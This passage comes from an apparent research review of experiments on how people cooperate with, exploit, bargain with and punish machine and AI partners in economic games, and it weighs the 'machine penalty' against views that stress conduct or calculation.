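| Robot acting alone | $6.11 | 0.00 |

The last column gives standardised coefficients, and a negative number means that people who invested less felt guiltier. This pattern appeared when another person stood to gain, but not when the robot acted alone.

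However, the lack of guilt did not change how much people invested. Investing can pay off for the investor, as cooperating can for the first player in the Trust game, so self-interest may have been enough to motivate them. Investors reported their guilt only after seeing the outcome, so it is unclear whether low guilt causes people to exploit machines or whether both follow from the belief that nobody gets hurt.

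### Who receives the machine's money

In a survey reported in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 299 people gave an average rating of 26 out of 100 to the idea that machines need or want money, and 83 to the same idea about humans. A player may reasonably conclude that taking money from a machine harms no one. But of the 160 earlier studies whose instructions Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis examined, 132 gave participants no information about who would receive the machine's earnings, and only nine named a human recipient.

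The researchers used two games to test how much this matters. In one, players called dictators chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for themselves. In the other, players made the same kind of choice after the partner had done something kind or unkind. The researchers also estimated how much weight players gave to the partner's earnings when the players were ahead. A player with a weight of 0.35 values a pound for the partner at 0.35 and a pound of their own at 0.65, and so would give up to about 54 pence to raise the partner's earnings by a pound.

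| Partner | Chose the less selfish option | Weight on the partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine, another participant receives its earnings | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine, its programmer receives them | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine, no information | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Machine "earns" the money itself | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine, nobody receives the money | 9.4% | about 0 |

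The gap between a human partner and a machine that players knew nothing else about was 15 points, and it shrank by nine or ten points when players were told that a person would receive the money. Over half of the gap in this experiment therefore depended on whether a person would benefit. The rest remained even though a person would lose out, and the researchers suggest that having a machine in between makes the person seem more distant.

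These weights also help explain the Trust game. A second player who shares gets 70 points, the same as the partner. Taking everything is worth 100 × (1 − weight), so sharing is the better choice only if the weight is above 0.3. The average weight is slightly above 0.3 for a human, slightly below it for a machine with a human recipient, and far below it for the other machines. Players vary around these averages, and about a third of second players did share with the AI.

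When players were behind, they gave their partner's earnings about the same weight, close to zero, whether the partner was a human or a machine. They disliked falling behind a machine as much as falling behind a person, but did not mind being ahead of a machine when no human received its earnings. The title of de Melo and Gratch (2015), *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, describes the same asymmetry.

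Karpus and colleagues tried a weaker version of this test. In two of their later experiments, participants read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Participants still exploited the AI in the Trust game. Exploitation fell somewhat in Chicken, but the researchers ran these experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants seemed more averse to risk and more willing to cooperate in general. Participants also may not have cared much about an unnamed institution.

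Players may also choose the belief that suits them. Among those given no information about the machine's earnings, 42 per cent said afterwards that nobody received the money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18 per cent gave this answer. Of these non-players, 21 per cent thought that the experimenter kept the money, compared with 4 per cent of the players. People who had acted selfishly seem to have preferred an explanation in which nobody lost. Weak concern for a machine may therefore be a cause of people's beliefs about it as well as a result.

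### Repeated games and the fear of retaliation

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues ran one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory for *Exploiting the machine* (2025). Some participants played with other people, and some played with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and played on a human's behalf.

Participants were as likely to cooperate with an agent as with a human in the one-shot games, but less likely to do so in the repeated games, which had a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also recorded participants' expectations. When participants expected their partner to cooperate, they were more likely to defect on an agent than on a human.

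The lack of a drop in cooperation in one-shot games seems to contradict Karpus and colleagues, but it may be because a person benefited from the agent's earnings. In von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment, the drop shrank to about six points when a person received the machine's earnings, and an effect that small is hard to detect without a large sample.

The drop in the repeated games is harder to interpret. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues see it as exploitation, but participants may simply have thought an agent was less likely to retaliate. A player can expect a partner to cooperate in this round and believe it will keep cooperating even if the player defects.

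Suppose a selfish player has ten rounds left, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and believes that the partner will cooperate until someone defects. Let *r* be the probability that the partner responds to a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, rather than continuing to cooperate. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting in all ten earns 5 in the first round and an average of 5 − 4*r* in each of the other nine, for a total of 50 − 36*r*. Cooperating therefore earns more only if *r* is above about 0.56. A player who estimates *r* at 0.7 for a human and 0.5 for an agent would cooperate only with the human, even though the player expects both to cooperate at first and cares about neither.

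Fear of retaliation cannot explain the results of the Trust and Reciprocity games, because the person who exploits the partner makes the last move. But it could explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a drop only in repeated games. If participants cared less about the agents, there should also have been some drop in the one-shot games. A supporter of the exploitation view could reply that several rounds of cooperation create an obligation towards a human but not towards an agent, so participants would care less about the agent only after playing for a while.

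Harrell and Traeger found that the gap grew when the partner always cooperated, which gives some support to the exploitation view. Their program never retaliated under either label, so if fear of retaliation were the only difference, the gap should have shrunk as participants learned this. But participants could learn it only by defecting. They defected sooner on supposed bots, so they may also have learned sooner that those partners wouldn't retaliate, which could widen the gap for a while.

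Other repeated-game experiments suggest that people think about consequences when they play with machines. Blonski and colleagues used a theoretical threshold for when cooperation should be possible, and found that it predicted people's play better when the algorithm maximised profit. Researchers could test the fear of retaliation more directly by asking players what they expect the partner to do after a defection. They could also compare defections in the last round, when neither kind of partner can respond.

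People do not always exploit machines more than they exploit other people. In Mutzner and colleagues' one-shot prisoner's dilemma, roughly 10 to 20 per cent of participants predicted that their partner would cooperate and then defected, whether the partner was labelled human or AI. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 17 per cent did so with a human and 24 per cent with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos found that participants who could chat with their partner before every round tended to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2 but only conditionally with another person.

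## The view that an agent's conduct matters more than its label

In several experiments, people treated a supposed machine much as they treated a supposed person. Some researchers consider these results typical and hold that people respond mainly to what a player does. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began repeating social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. They found that participants applied many of the same social rules to the computer, a finding they summarized as "computers are social actors".

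### Politeness, help and promises

People usually speak more kindly of someone's work to that person than to someone else. In their best-known experiment, from 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people show computers the same politeness. Students worked with a computer that taught them facts about American culture, tested them, and then marked the test while praising its own teaching. The computer used only text and never called itself "I". Students who then rated it on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on an index out of ten, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5.

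Nass and colleagues argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, even from a machine. If so, familiarity with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants instead of 20, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. But participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite on both.

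*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the older finding still holds for chatbots and large language models, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is a reason to expect people to respond socially to an agent that talks, but a weaker reason to expect the same response to a bot that appears only as a label and a series of moves.

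Nass and colleagues also found that American users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, which resembles conditional cooperation. If people also keep promises to machines, an agent that can make and keep promises should be able to sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. Ng tested this in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), using a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Each participant had a cooperative or uncooperative partner, either human or AI, and players could propose and commit to cooperation before they chose.

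When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80 to 90 per cent of participants responded in kind, and more than 75 per cent then kept their word. If the partner went on proposing cooperation and keeping its promises, about 60 to 80 per cent of participants did the same, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

These ranges are wide enough to include a ten-point penalty. Ng also called the choices "cooperate" and "defect", words that many researchers avoid because they may bias players. Ng eventually paid everyone the maximum, so participants who guessed this would happen could keep their promises without losing money. The effect of a partner's conduct is also hard to separate from the effect of communicating with it. Anwar and Georgalos let participants chat with GPT-5.2 and likewise found that cooperation with it was at first comparable to cooperation between people.

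### One bot in a group of four

Mutzner and colleagues removed communication altogether. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that people would contribute less, and respond less to their group, if they believed one member was an AI. Their participants played ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier, in groups of three people and one bot. Of the 236 people in the final sample, 114 read that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI. Participants did not know whether the bot would give everything, give nothing or match the group's average.

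Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40 by the last round. Groups with a supposed human gave only a few tokens more. The researchers modelled how each contribution depended on the previous round. A participant gave 1.4 tokens more for every ten extra tokens the others had given, and 2.8 more for every ten extra the participant had given. Contributions also fell by about 0.6 tokens a round. People responded to their group's contributions almost equally strongly under the two labels (p = 0.80 for the difference).

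A non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small to detect a real one, so Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a gap of more than five tokens in either direction. They estimated that participants gave 0.40 tokens less under the AI label, with a standard error of 2.03. This estimate is 2.27 standard errors from a five-token drop (p = 0.012) and 2.66 from a five-token rise (p = 0.004), so the researchers call the two conditions equivalent within five tokens. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more.

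The test was not part of the registered plan, and five tokens is about an eighth of what participants typically gave. Two features of the model also make the result less secure:

- It compares people whose own and whose group's previous contributions were the same. If the label lowers contributions in one round and the reduction carries over to the next, the model counts only the new part each time. With the carry-over that the researchers estimated, a steady direct effect of 3.75 tokens would build up to a gap of about 3.75 ÷ (1 − 0.28 − 0.14) = 6.5 tokens.
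- It allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, although the three people in a group were reacting to one another. This may make the estimate look more precise than it is. A standard error 40 per cent larger would stretch the confidence interval just past five tokens.

Even with both corrections, the interval would not include a ten-token drop, so the study is fairly good evidence against a large penalty in this kind of group.

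After the ten rounds, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that habits of cooperation would carry over better from groups that seemed entirely human. But about half of the participants from those groups cooperated, compared with a similar or higher share from groups with a supposed AI, reaching about two-thirds where the bot had matched the group's average. Participants who had contributed more in the group were more likely to cooperate, to nearly the same degree under both labels. Because the partner could have been any member of the earlier group, the game tests what people carry over from a mixed group but doesn't test well how they treat a partner they know to be an AI.

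People's sense of what they ought to do also differed little. On a four-point scale of social acceptability, participants rated contributing nothing 1.3 on average, contributing half 3.2 and contributing everything about 3.5, with no significant difference between labels. In the survey that followed, people with a supposed AI in their group were less likely to say they had matched their behaviour to what the group expected (p = 0.031). This was one of eight general questions, so the result could easily be due to chance.

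### Why the researchers narrowed their claim

Mutzner and colleagues first released the study in January 2026 as *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. They claimed in the subtitle that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation, and wrote that cooperative norms extend "seamlessly" to artificial partners. By August they had added "Bounded" to the title, and they now claim equivalence only under the conditions of their experiment, in which participants saw an anonymous total, could not communicate or punish, and were in mostly human groups.

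The bot made only one of the four contributions, and participants could not see how much it gave because they were shown an anonymous total. Mutzner and colleagues warn that people might respond differently if they could see what the AI did. They also do not claim that people regard an AI as a moral equal or trust it as much as a person. Nass and colleagues thought people responded automatically to human-like cues, whereas Mutzner and colleagues, who gave participants almost no such cues, argue that people followed the behaviour of the group.

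The original subtitle was also misleading about whose behaviour mattered. One bot gave everything and another gave nothing, but the bot's strategy had no significant effect on contributions. The small estimated response to other players helps explain this. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing raises the average contribution of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens. If people give 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in that average, they will give only about five more tokens in the next round. The study therefore shows that people responded to their group, but not that an agent's conduct matters more than its label, since neither the bot's strategy nor its label had a detectable effect.

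### Following a majority of bots

Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani studied people who had no human partners at all. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, 1,997 people in the United Kingdom each played 11 rounds against 20 bots. The instructions called the opponents "Bots" for about half of the participants and "Players" for the rest. After each round, participants saw what the opponents had chosen. The payoffs for each pairing with a bot amounted to this:

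| | Bot cooperates | Bot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Participant defects | 10 | 0 |

This is a minority game, in which the less popular choice earns more. If a share *f* of the bots cooperates, a participant earns an average of 6*f* + 4(1 − *f*) per bot by cooperating and 10*f* by defecting. These are equal when *f* is one half. When 10 per cent of the bots cooperate, cooperating earns 4.2 and defecting earns 1. When 90 per cent do, cooperating earns 5.8 and defecting earns 9. The bots followed a script that gradually raised their cooperation from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever the participant did.

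Participants cooperated 64 per cent of the time when the bots were evenly split, and 52 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the bots cooperated. On average, they moved towards defection, the better-paying choice, but by much less than would have maximised their payoff. The researchers counted 30 per cent of participants as "herding" because they cooperated more often when most bots cooperated than when most defected. Half did the opposite, and the other 20 per cent did not change.

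The 30 per cent figure probably overstates how many people were following the crowd. Each participant had only about five rounds on either side of the even split, and someone who cooperated at random in 60 per cent of rounds would be classed as herding about 37 per cent of the time. Still, the groups were not purely a product of chance, because they also behaved differently when the bots were evenly split, which the classification ignored. In those rounds, participants classed as herding cooperated 83 per cent of the time, and those classed as following the minority cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Some of the people classed as herding may have been conditional cooperators, since cooperation in this game always leaves the other player better off.

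The label made almost no difference to how participants behaved. Cooperation differed by about one percentage point between those who read "Bots" and those who read "Players", and similar shares of both groups followed the majority. The researchers conclude that people may keep following bots on social media even when platforms label them.

This result is harder to explain on the exploitation view than the one from mixed groups. All 20 opponents were bots, so participants who knew this could exploit them without harming any person. On that view, they should have defected more than the other participants in the late rounds, when most bots were cooperating. According to the published estimates, however, they were about one percentage point more likely to cooperate when 90 per cent of the bots did.

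The study's weak point is that the comparison group may not have taken "Players" to mean humans. The researchers point out that the wording changed what participants thought of their opponents' strategies, so participants had at least noticed it. But the article is inconsistent about how those beliefs changed. It reports that 41 per cent of those who read "Bots" and 28 per cent of the rest thought their opponents followed the majority, then later states that reading "Bots" made people less likely to think so.

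### The case for a hidden penalty

Researchers who find a machine penalty can reply that these experiments gave people little opportunity to treat the machine differently. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, a player who kept a token gained 0.625 tokens and cost each of the other three members 0.375. Anyone who wanted to take advantage of the bot therefore also had to take twice as much in total from the other two humans.

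The result that Mutzner and colleagues report is compatible both with no penalty for machine partners and with a substantial penalty that the presence of two humans diluted. Suppose people would give ten tokens less if all three of their partners were machines, and each machine accounted for an equal part of the drop. A single machine would then lower contributions by 3.3 tokens, which is within the study's confidence interval. The result also fits Makovi and colleagues' finding that contributions fell clearly when people believed all of their partners were machines. A stronger test would let players see each member's moves and know which members were bots, as in Shirado and Christakis's visible-bot condition.

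Sample size is also a problem for the single prisoner's dilemma. With 114 people under one label and 122 under the other, the margin of error on the difference in cooperation is about 13 percentage points either way. A true drop of ten points, the size that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported, would have had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result. Researchers would need nearly 400 people under each label to raise that chance to 80 per cent. The herding experiment avoids this problem with a sample chosen to be large enough to detect a ten-point difference 95 per cent of the time.

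A study can also have enough data to rule out a ten-point drop in cooperation and still miss a change in people's motives. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and predict each partner's choice. Participants cooperated with 52 per cent of supposed humans and 49 per cent of supposed AIs (p = 0.138). If each decision is treated as independent, that p-value implies a gap of between about −1 and 7 points in favour of humans.

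Participants were clearly paying attention to labels, because the partners also had a stated gender, and people cooperated with 55 per cent of female AIs but only 40 per cent of male ones. Mutzner and colleagues cite the study in support of their own result. But the predictions that Bazazi and colleagues collected allow a more detailed comparison of how participants behaved:

| | Partner stated to be human | Partner stated to be an AI |
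|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 52% | 49% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34% | 30% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14% | 21% |

Participants exploited supposed AIs about 1.5 times as often as supposed humans, but they were less likely to defect against AIs out of distrust, and the two differences largely cancelled out. In a game that leaves no room for distrust, the difference in exploitation might not be offset. That would fit the 41-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found among second players in the Trust game.

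## The view that people treat a machine as a more calculating player

Many economists who matched people with computer players wanted to know how people reason about an opponent. This work led to the view that people expect a machine to calculate better and make fewer mistakes than a person, and so play closer to what game theory predicts when they know they are facing one. Competitive games are a good place to test this because players have no cooperation to withdraw.

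### The beauty contest

In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers had to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest.

A player with no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50 and guess two thirds of that, about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way guesses two thirds of 33, or 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and eventually zero. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium because, if everyone guesses it, no player can do better by changing only their own number. People usually stop after a few steps, so a very low guess suggests that a player expects the others to reason unusually far.

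In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three for a prize of £3, which tied winners shared. Each student played against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students did not see any results until the end.

| | Against two students | Against two language models |
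|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Students who guessed zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, and 38 per cent guessed higher, by an average of 7. Much of the overall shift came from the extra guesses of zero, and without them the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.060).

The researchers also asked whether the strongest reasoners were the ones who shifted. They identified strong reasoners partly through a two-player version of the game, in which the lower number always wins. If one player picks 20 and the other 50, for example, the target is about 23, which is closer to 20. Zero can never lose in that version, so choosing it suggests that a player has understood the game. Twelve students passed this test and two checks on the consistency of their choices, and they made four of the 11 zero guesses against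 the models. The evidence that they chose zero more often than other students is weak (p = 0.066), and the article lists 17 people in this group for that comparison instead of 12.

Six of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models said the models could reason their way to it. Four others, to the researchers' surprise, expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that all three players would share the prize. Three of these four were among the strongest reasoners.

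The group gains nothing by cooperating in this game, since the prize is £3 however many players share it. But an agreement to share it would hold only if everyone picked zero. If all three players planned to pick 25, one of them could switch to 24 and take the whole prize. A student who trusts the models to cooperate and a student who trusts them to calculate will therefore both guess zero, and only their explanations will show which behaviour they expected.

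Both models guessed 50, which takes no steps of reasoning. The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because when one player picks zero and the other two pick 50, the average is 33 and the target is 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. Those models are now old, and *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) gives the same game to language models, with prompts that describe the opponents as either humans or other AI models. According to the paper, models now share the students' assumption that a machine reasons better than a person.

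Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of the label. The instructions called the opponents "advanced" language models, which tends to encourage low guesses. The students also always played against people first, so they had longer to think about the game before they played against the models. In one session, the three-player game against students was the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the gap in average guesses fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer significant (p = 0.153).

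The effect also does not seem unique to machines. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment by Agranov and colleagues, in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. People may treat a machine as they would any opponent with a reputation for being clever.

That reputation probably matters less once players can watch what an opponent does. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had some participants play a repeated competitive game against another person and others against a computer. One program predicted a person's next move from past moves, and a more sophisticated one also accounted for how its own moves affected the person. Participants did about as well against computers as against people, and showed only a trend towards more strategic learning against computers.

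### Markets with algorithmic traders

Expectations about other people's reasoning also matter in experimental asset markets. Participants trade shares that pay a dividend in each of a known number of periods. If a share pays 10 pence on average in each of ten periods, it is worth £1 at the start and 10 pence just before the last dividend. Participants can work this out, yet prices typically climb far above the true value and crash near the end. Someone who knows that a share is worth 80 pence may still pay £1.20 for it, hoping to sell it for £1.30.

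A person trading only with perfectly rational machines has no such hope. March describes an experiment by Akiyama and colleagues (2017) in which one person traded with computers and knew that they followed the equilibrium strategy. Mispricing was half as large as in markets made up of people. Some of that reduction may have come from the computers' own trades, because computers that don't overpay help keep prices down whatever the person believes.

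Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), also in March's review, removed this problem by comparing two sets of markets in which every trader was human. Participants in the first set knew this, while those in the second knew only that algorithms might be present. Bubbles and price swings were smaller in the second set. Since no algorithm traded in either, expecting that algorithms might be present must have made the difference. This is some of the best evidence for the economists' view, but it doesn't show what the traders were thinking. They may have expected algorithms to price shares correctly, or just been wary of an unknown opponent that could outwit them.

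Such wariness would have some basis. March reports two experiments in which sophisticated trading algorithms earned more than people in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers continually post and accept offers. But Duersch and colleagues (2010) found that participants in a simulated market beat many simple learning algorithms, although they could not beat one that worked by imitation.

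### Rational play and selfish play

March concludes from the 90 studies that people act "more selfishly and more rational" with computer players. These are separate changes, since a more rational player reasons better, or expects the other side to reason better, while a more selfish player cares less about what the other side gets. Researchers can observe the change in rationality almost on its own in a beauty contest or an asset market, because players there have little opportunity for kindness. In a one-shot public goods game, a selfish player who reasons well contributes nothing, so a fall in contributions could come from either change.

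Public goods experiments with computer players show how hard it is to separate social motives from confusion. In the experiments with replayed contributions, which began with Houser and Kurzban (2002), people contributed about half as much with computers as with other people. The usual interpretation is that kindness or reciprocity explains the missing half and confusion explains the rest, since contributing to a computer's earnings benefits nobody.

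Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Kindly Confused?*, dispute the second part of this interpretation. In two studies, they found that "social" variables predicted how much people cooperated with computers, which should not happen if people had merely misunderstood the game. If they are right, people keep some of their social habits with a machine rather than becoming the purely selfish players of economic theory.

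Another difficulty is that many of the studies in March's review changed more than the label. About half of them used computers that followed an equilibrium strategy, and in 37 of the 46 such treatments, the researchers explained the strategy to participants in full. These participants knew how the machine would play, and they might have played just as rationally against a person whose moves they could predict equally well. March adds that participants may take a description of the computer's strategy as advice on how to play.

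Studies come closer to testing the effect of the label itself when the computers copy human play and participants learn little about how they do it. March finds that behaviour in these studies generally moves towards the equilibrium. For example, Teubner and colleagues (2015) ran an auction experiment in which the computers repeated bids that people had made in an earlier session. Participants who knew only that they were bidding against computers bid less and showed less emotional arousal than participants who faced people. Calmer bidders may play more rationally without having any view on how well the computer reasons.

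How much people gain from removing uncertainty about their opponents varies greatly between games. March finds that this uncertainty explains much of the departure from equilibrium in asset markets but very little in auctions, where people make similar mistakes against computers whose strategy they know. The gain also depends on the player. In coordination games that Hanaki and colleagues (2016) studied, replacing the other person with a predictable computer mainly improved the choices of people with high cognitive ability. The beauty contest results suggest the same pattern.

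People do not always treat computers as formidable. In zero-sum games, they often learn to exploit a program's weaknesses, even when they know little about it beforehand. For example, if a program shows heads 60 per cent of the time in a coin-matching game, a player who always bets on heads will win 60 per cent of the rounds. March reports that people can also learn to exploit fairly sophisticated learning algorithms. This fits the idea that people become more rational against machines, since a calculating player looks for weaknesses in any opponent. It fits less well with the idea that they do so because they respect the machine's reasoning.

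### Unfair offers and retaliation

Bargaining is a harder test for this view, because people often give up money to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, a player who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, but human responders frequently reject low offers. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people rejected unfair offers less often when the offers came from a computer. Swiderska, Krumhuber and Kappas (2023) likewise write that research on decision-making suggests clear differences in how people respond to humans and computers. A calculating responder would understandably take the money, since a computer has no intentions to resent.

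Experiments with longer negotiations gave some support to this account. Suppose two players take turns to propose a split of £10, which shrinks to £5 after one rejection, to £2.50 after two and to nothing after three. The first player also makes the third proposal and could then keep the whole £2.50. The second player must therefore offer £2.50 of the £5 in the second round, which leaves £2.50. In equilibrium, then, the first player offers only £2.50 of the original £10. Johnson and colleagues (2002) had people play a game of this type with computers that followed the equilibrium strategy. March reports that participants moved closer to the equilibrium but did not reach it. They also stayed closer to it when they later bargained with people, so some had probably learned how the game worked.

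More recent results are less favourable to this view. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) compared human opponents with algorithms that either imitated people or maximised their own gains, and with an algorithm that was not explained. Participants generally treated all of them alike, although the description of the algorithm should have mattered if people adjusted to how calculating they thought an opponent was. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, a study of a 21-round ultimatum game, participants were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human, the reverse of the classic result.

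The largest body of evidence concerns retaliation. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who became about as angry with an unfair algorithm as with an unfair person and gave up their own money to punish it just as often. The research appears to be by Eng and Yam, who found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people punish machines for wrongdoing but do not consistently feel that the punishment has restored justice. According to Dolan, people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine responded to the punishment by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers.

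It is strange for a calculating player to pay to punish a machine that cannot suffer, and then to get less satisfaction from it. One possible motive is to change how the machine will behave. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had participants accept or reject offers in an ultimatum game when their choices would train an AI. As the title indicates, people gave up money to make the AI fairer. But this motive makes sense only if the machine learns and the player, or someone else, will meet it later.

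A simpler explanation is that people dislike ending up with less than a machine. Suppose a responder loses *b* pounds' worth of satisfaction for every pound by which the proposer is ahead. Accepting £2 out of £10 is then worth 2 − 6*b*, because the proposer keeps £8. Rejecting is worth nothing, so the responder rejects if *b* is above one third. Guilt plays no part in this decision. In the experiment on machine earnings by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, people disliked falling behind a machine about as much as falling behind a person, but minded being ahead of a machine much less than being ahead of a person. Such people would make stingy offers to a machine and still reject its unfair offers.

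In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people take turns making offers. Proposers offered less to an AI than to a human. Responders became significantly more willing to accept an AI's unfair offers when another person might benefit from its earnings. Calculation alone doesn't easily explain the responders' behavior, because who benefits from the AI's earnings changes neither the responder's own payoff nor how well the AI reasons.

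### Calculation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The experiment by Blonski and colleagues makes it possible to check the economists' view against a numerical prediction about cooperation. They recruited 1,847 people online, each of whom played ten supergames of the prisoner's dilemma and knew which of three kinds of opponent to expect:

- another participant
- an algorithm that imitated earlier participants by drawing on what they had done in similar situations
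- an algorithm that had learned to maximise its own earnings by playing against the imitator.

Players earned 90 points each for mutual cooperation and 40 each for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 120 and the cooperator nothing. Let *N* be the average number of rounds in a supergame, and suppose that a player is choosing between grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects) and constant defection. The player's average earnings are:

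| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses grim trigger | 90*N* | 40(*N* − 1) |
| Player always defects | 120 + 40(*N* − 1) | 40*N* |

If both kinds of partner are equally likely, grim trigger earns more when 50*N* exceeds 120, that is, when the game averages more than 2.4 rounds. The theory that Blonski and colleagues tested predicts cooperation above this threshold and defection below it. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in games that average as few as 1.6 rounds, but between 1.6 and 2.4 rounds it is too risky for a player who is this unsure of the partner.

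The researchers chose two game lengths below the threshold and one above it. These are the shares of participants who cooperated in the opening round, leaving out each person's first three supergames:

| Average length (chance of another round) | With a human | With the imitator | With the profit-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 rounds (40%) | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 2.2 rounds (55%) | 53% | 30% | 8% |
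| 6.7 rounds (85%) | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Participants who played the profit-maximiser followed the theory most closely. Their cooperation was 48 percentage points higher in the long games than in the short ones, compared with 29 points among people who played each other. The increase was 37 points with the imitator, not significantly different from the increase with humans (p = 0.101).

The close fit with the profit-maximiser is due in large part to how the algorithm played. It had learned to play exactly as the theory predicts, never opening with cooperation in the shorter games and always doing so in the long ones. More than half of participants cooperated at the start of their first supergame, whatever kind of opponent they had. In the shorter games, cooperation with the profit-maximiser fell sharply after one supergame and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Participants may have expected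 a calculating opponent from the start, but they also learned from experience that the algorithm was one.

The imitator tests the label better because it behaved like a person. Participants cooperated less with it at every game length. This brought them closer to the theory in the shorter games, where it predicts no cooperation, but further from it in the long games. If people had only reasoned more carefully against a machine, they should have cooperated more in the long games, where cooperation pays. Weaker concern for a machine would explain a drop at all three lengths. The experimenters kept the algorithms' earnings but did not explain this in the instructions.

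The long games with the profit-maximiser are also a problem for the economists' view. The algorithm always opened with cooperation, but 43 per cent of participants opened with defection. They earned 87 points a round on average and the algorithm 56, while people who played each other earned about 70. Someone who expected a shrewd opponent would be unlikely to open with defection, although a calculating player would certainly exploit an algorithm that did not punish it.

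More calculation can also increase cooperation. In an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (1993), which March describes, participants knew they had a 50 per cent chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat. They cooperated more than participants in sessions without computers, because even a selfish player does well to cooperate with a partner that will reciprocate. March (2021), in *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, the published version of the review, concludes that people can cooperate with computer players as much as with one another, depending on what they know about the computers. The economists' view therefore predicts less cooperation where defecting pays and more where the machine is known to reciprocate, rather than a machine penalty in every repeated game.

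That prediction does not match the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. People kept cooperating less with a partner they thought was a bot, even when that partner was S++, an algorithm that rewarded cooperation. Their losses are hard to explain as the result of better calculation, although the researchers had not told them how the bot would respond.

The view explains least about games that people play only once. A selfish player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma however well the partner reasons. Only conditional cooperators would have a new reason to defect, if they expected a calculating machine to defect on them. But Karpus and colleagues found that people trusted an AI to cooperate about as much as they trusted a human. Second players in the Trust game had nothing to predict, so the large drop in their cooperation can only come from greater selfishness towards the machine.

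## How large the drop is across studies and countries

In the experiments behind these four views, the machine penalty ranges from nothing measurable to 41 percentage points. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) estimated averages across a much larger set of studies and found that people are clearly less generous to agents than to other people, but make nearly the same choices with both in strategic games.

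### What the review pooled

In February 2024, Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies published in English since 2000. They found 162 that met their criteria and could pool the results of 146, published between 2003 and 2024. Each study had to compare how adults responded to an agent and to a human in the same task. Participants had to interact with one partner at a time, and the two partners had to perform equally well. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech to a robot or a human evaluator. The experimenters matched the evaluators' height and had both deliver the same scripted feedback.

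Matching the partners' performance doesn't fully isolate the effect of the label, because the partners could still differ in voice and appearance. In some of the studies, participants only imagined the encounter.

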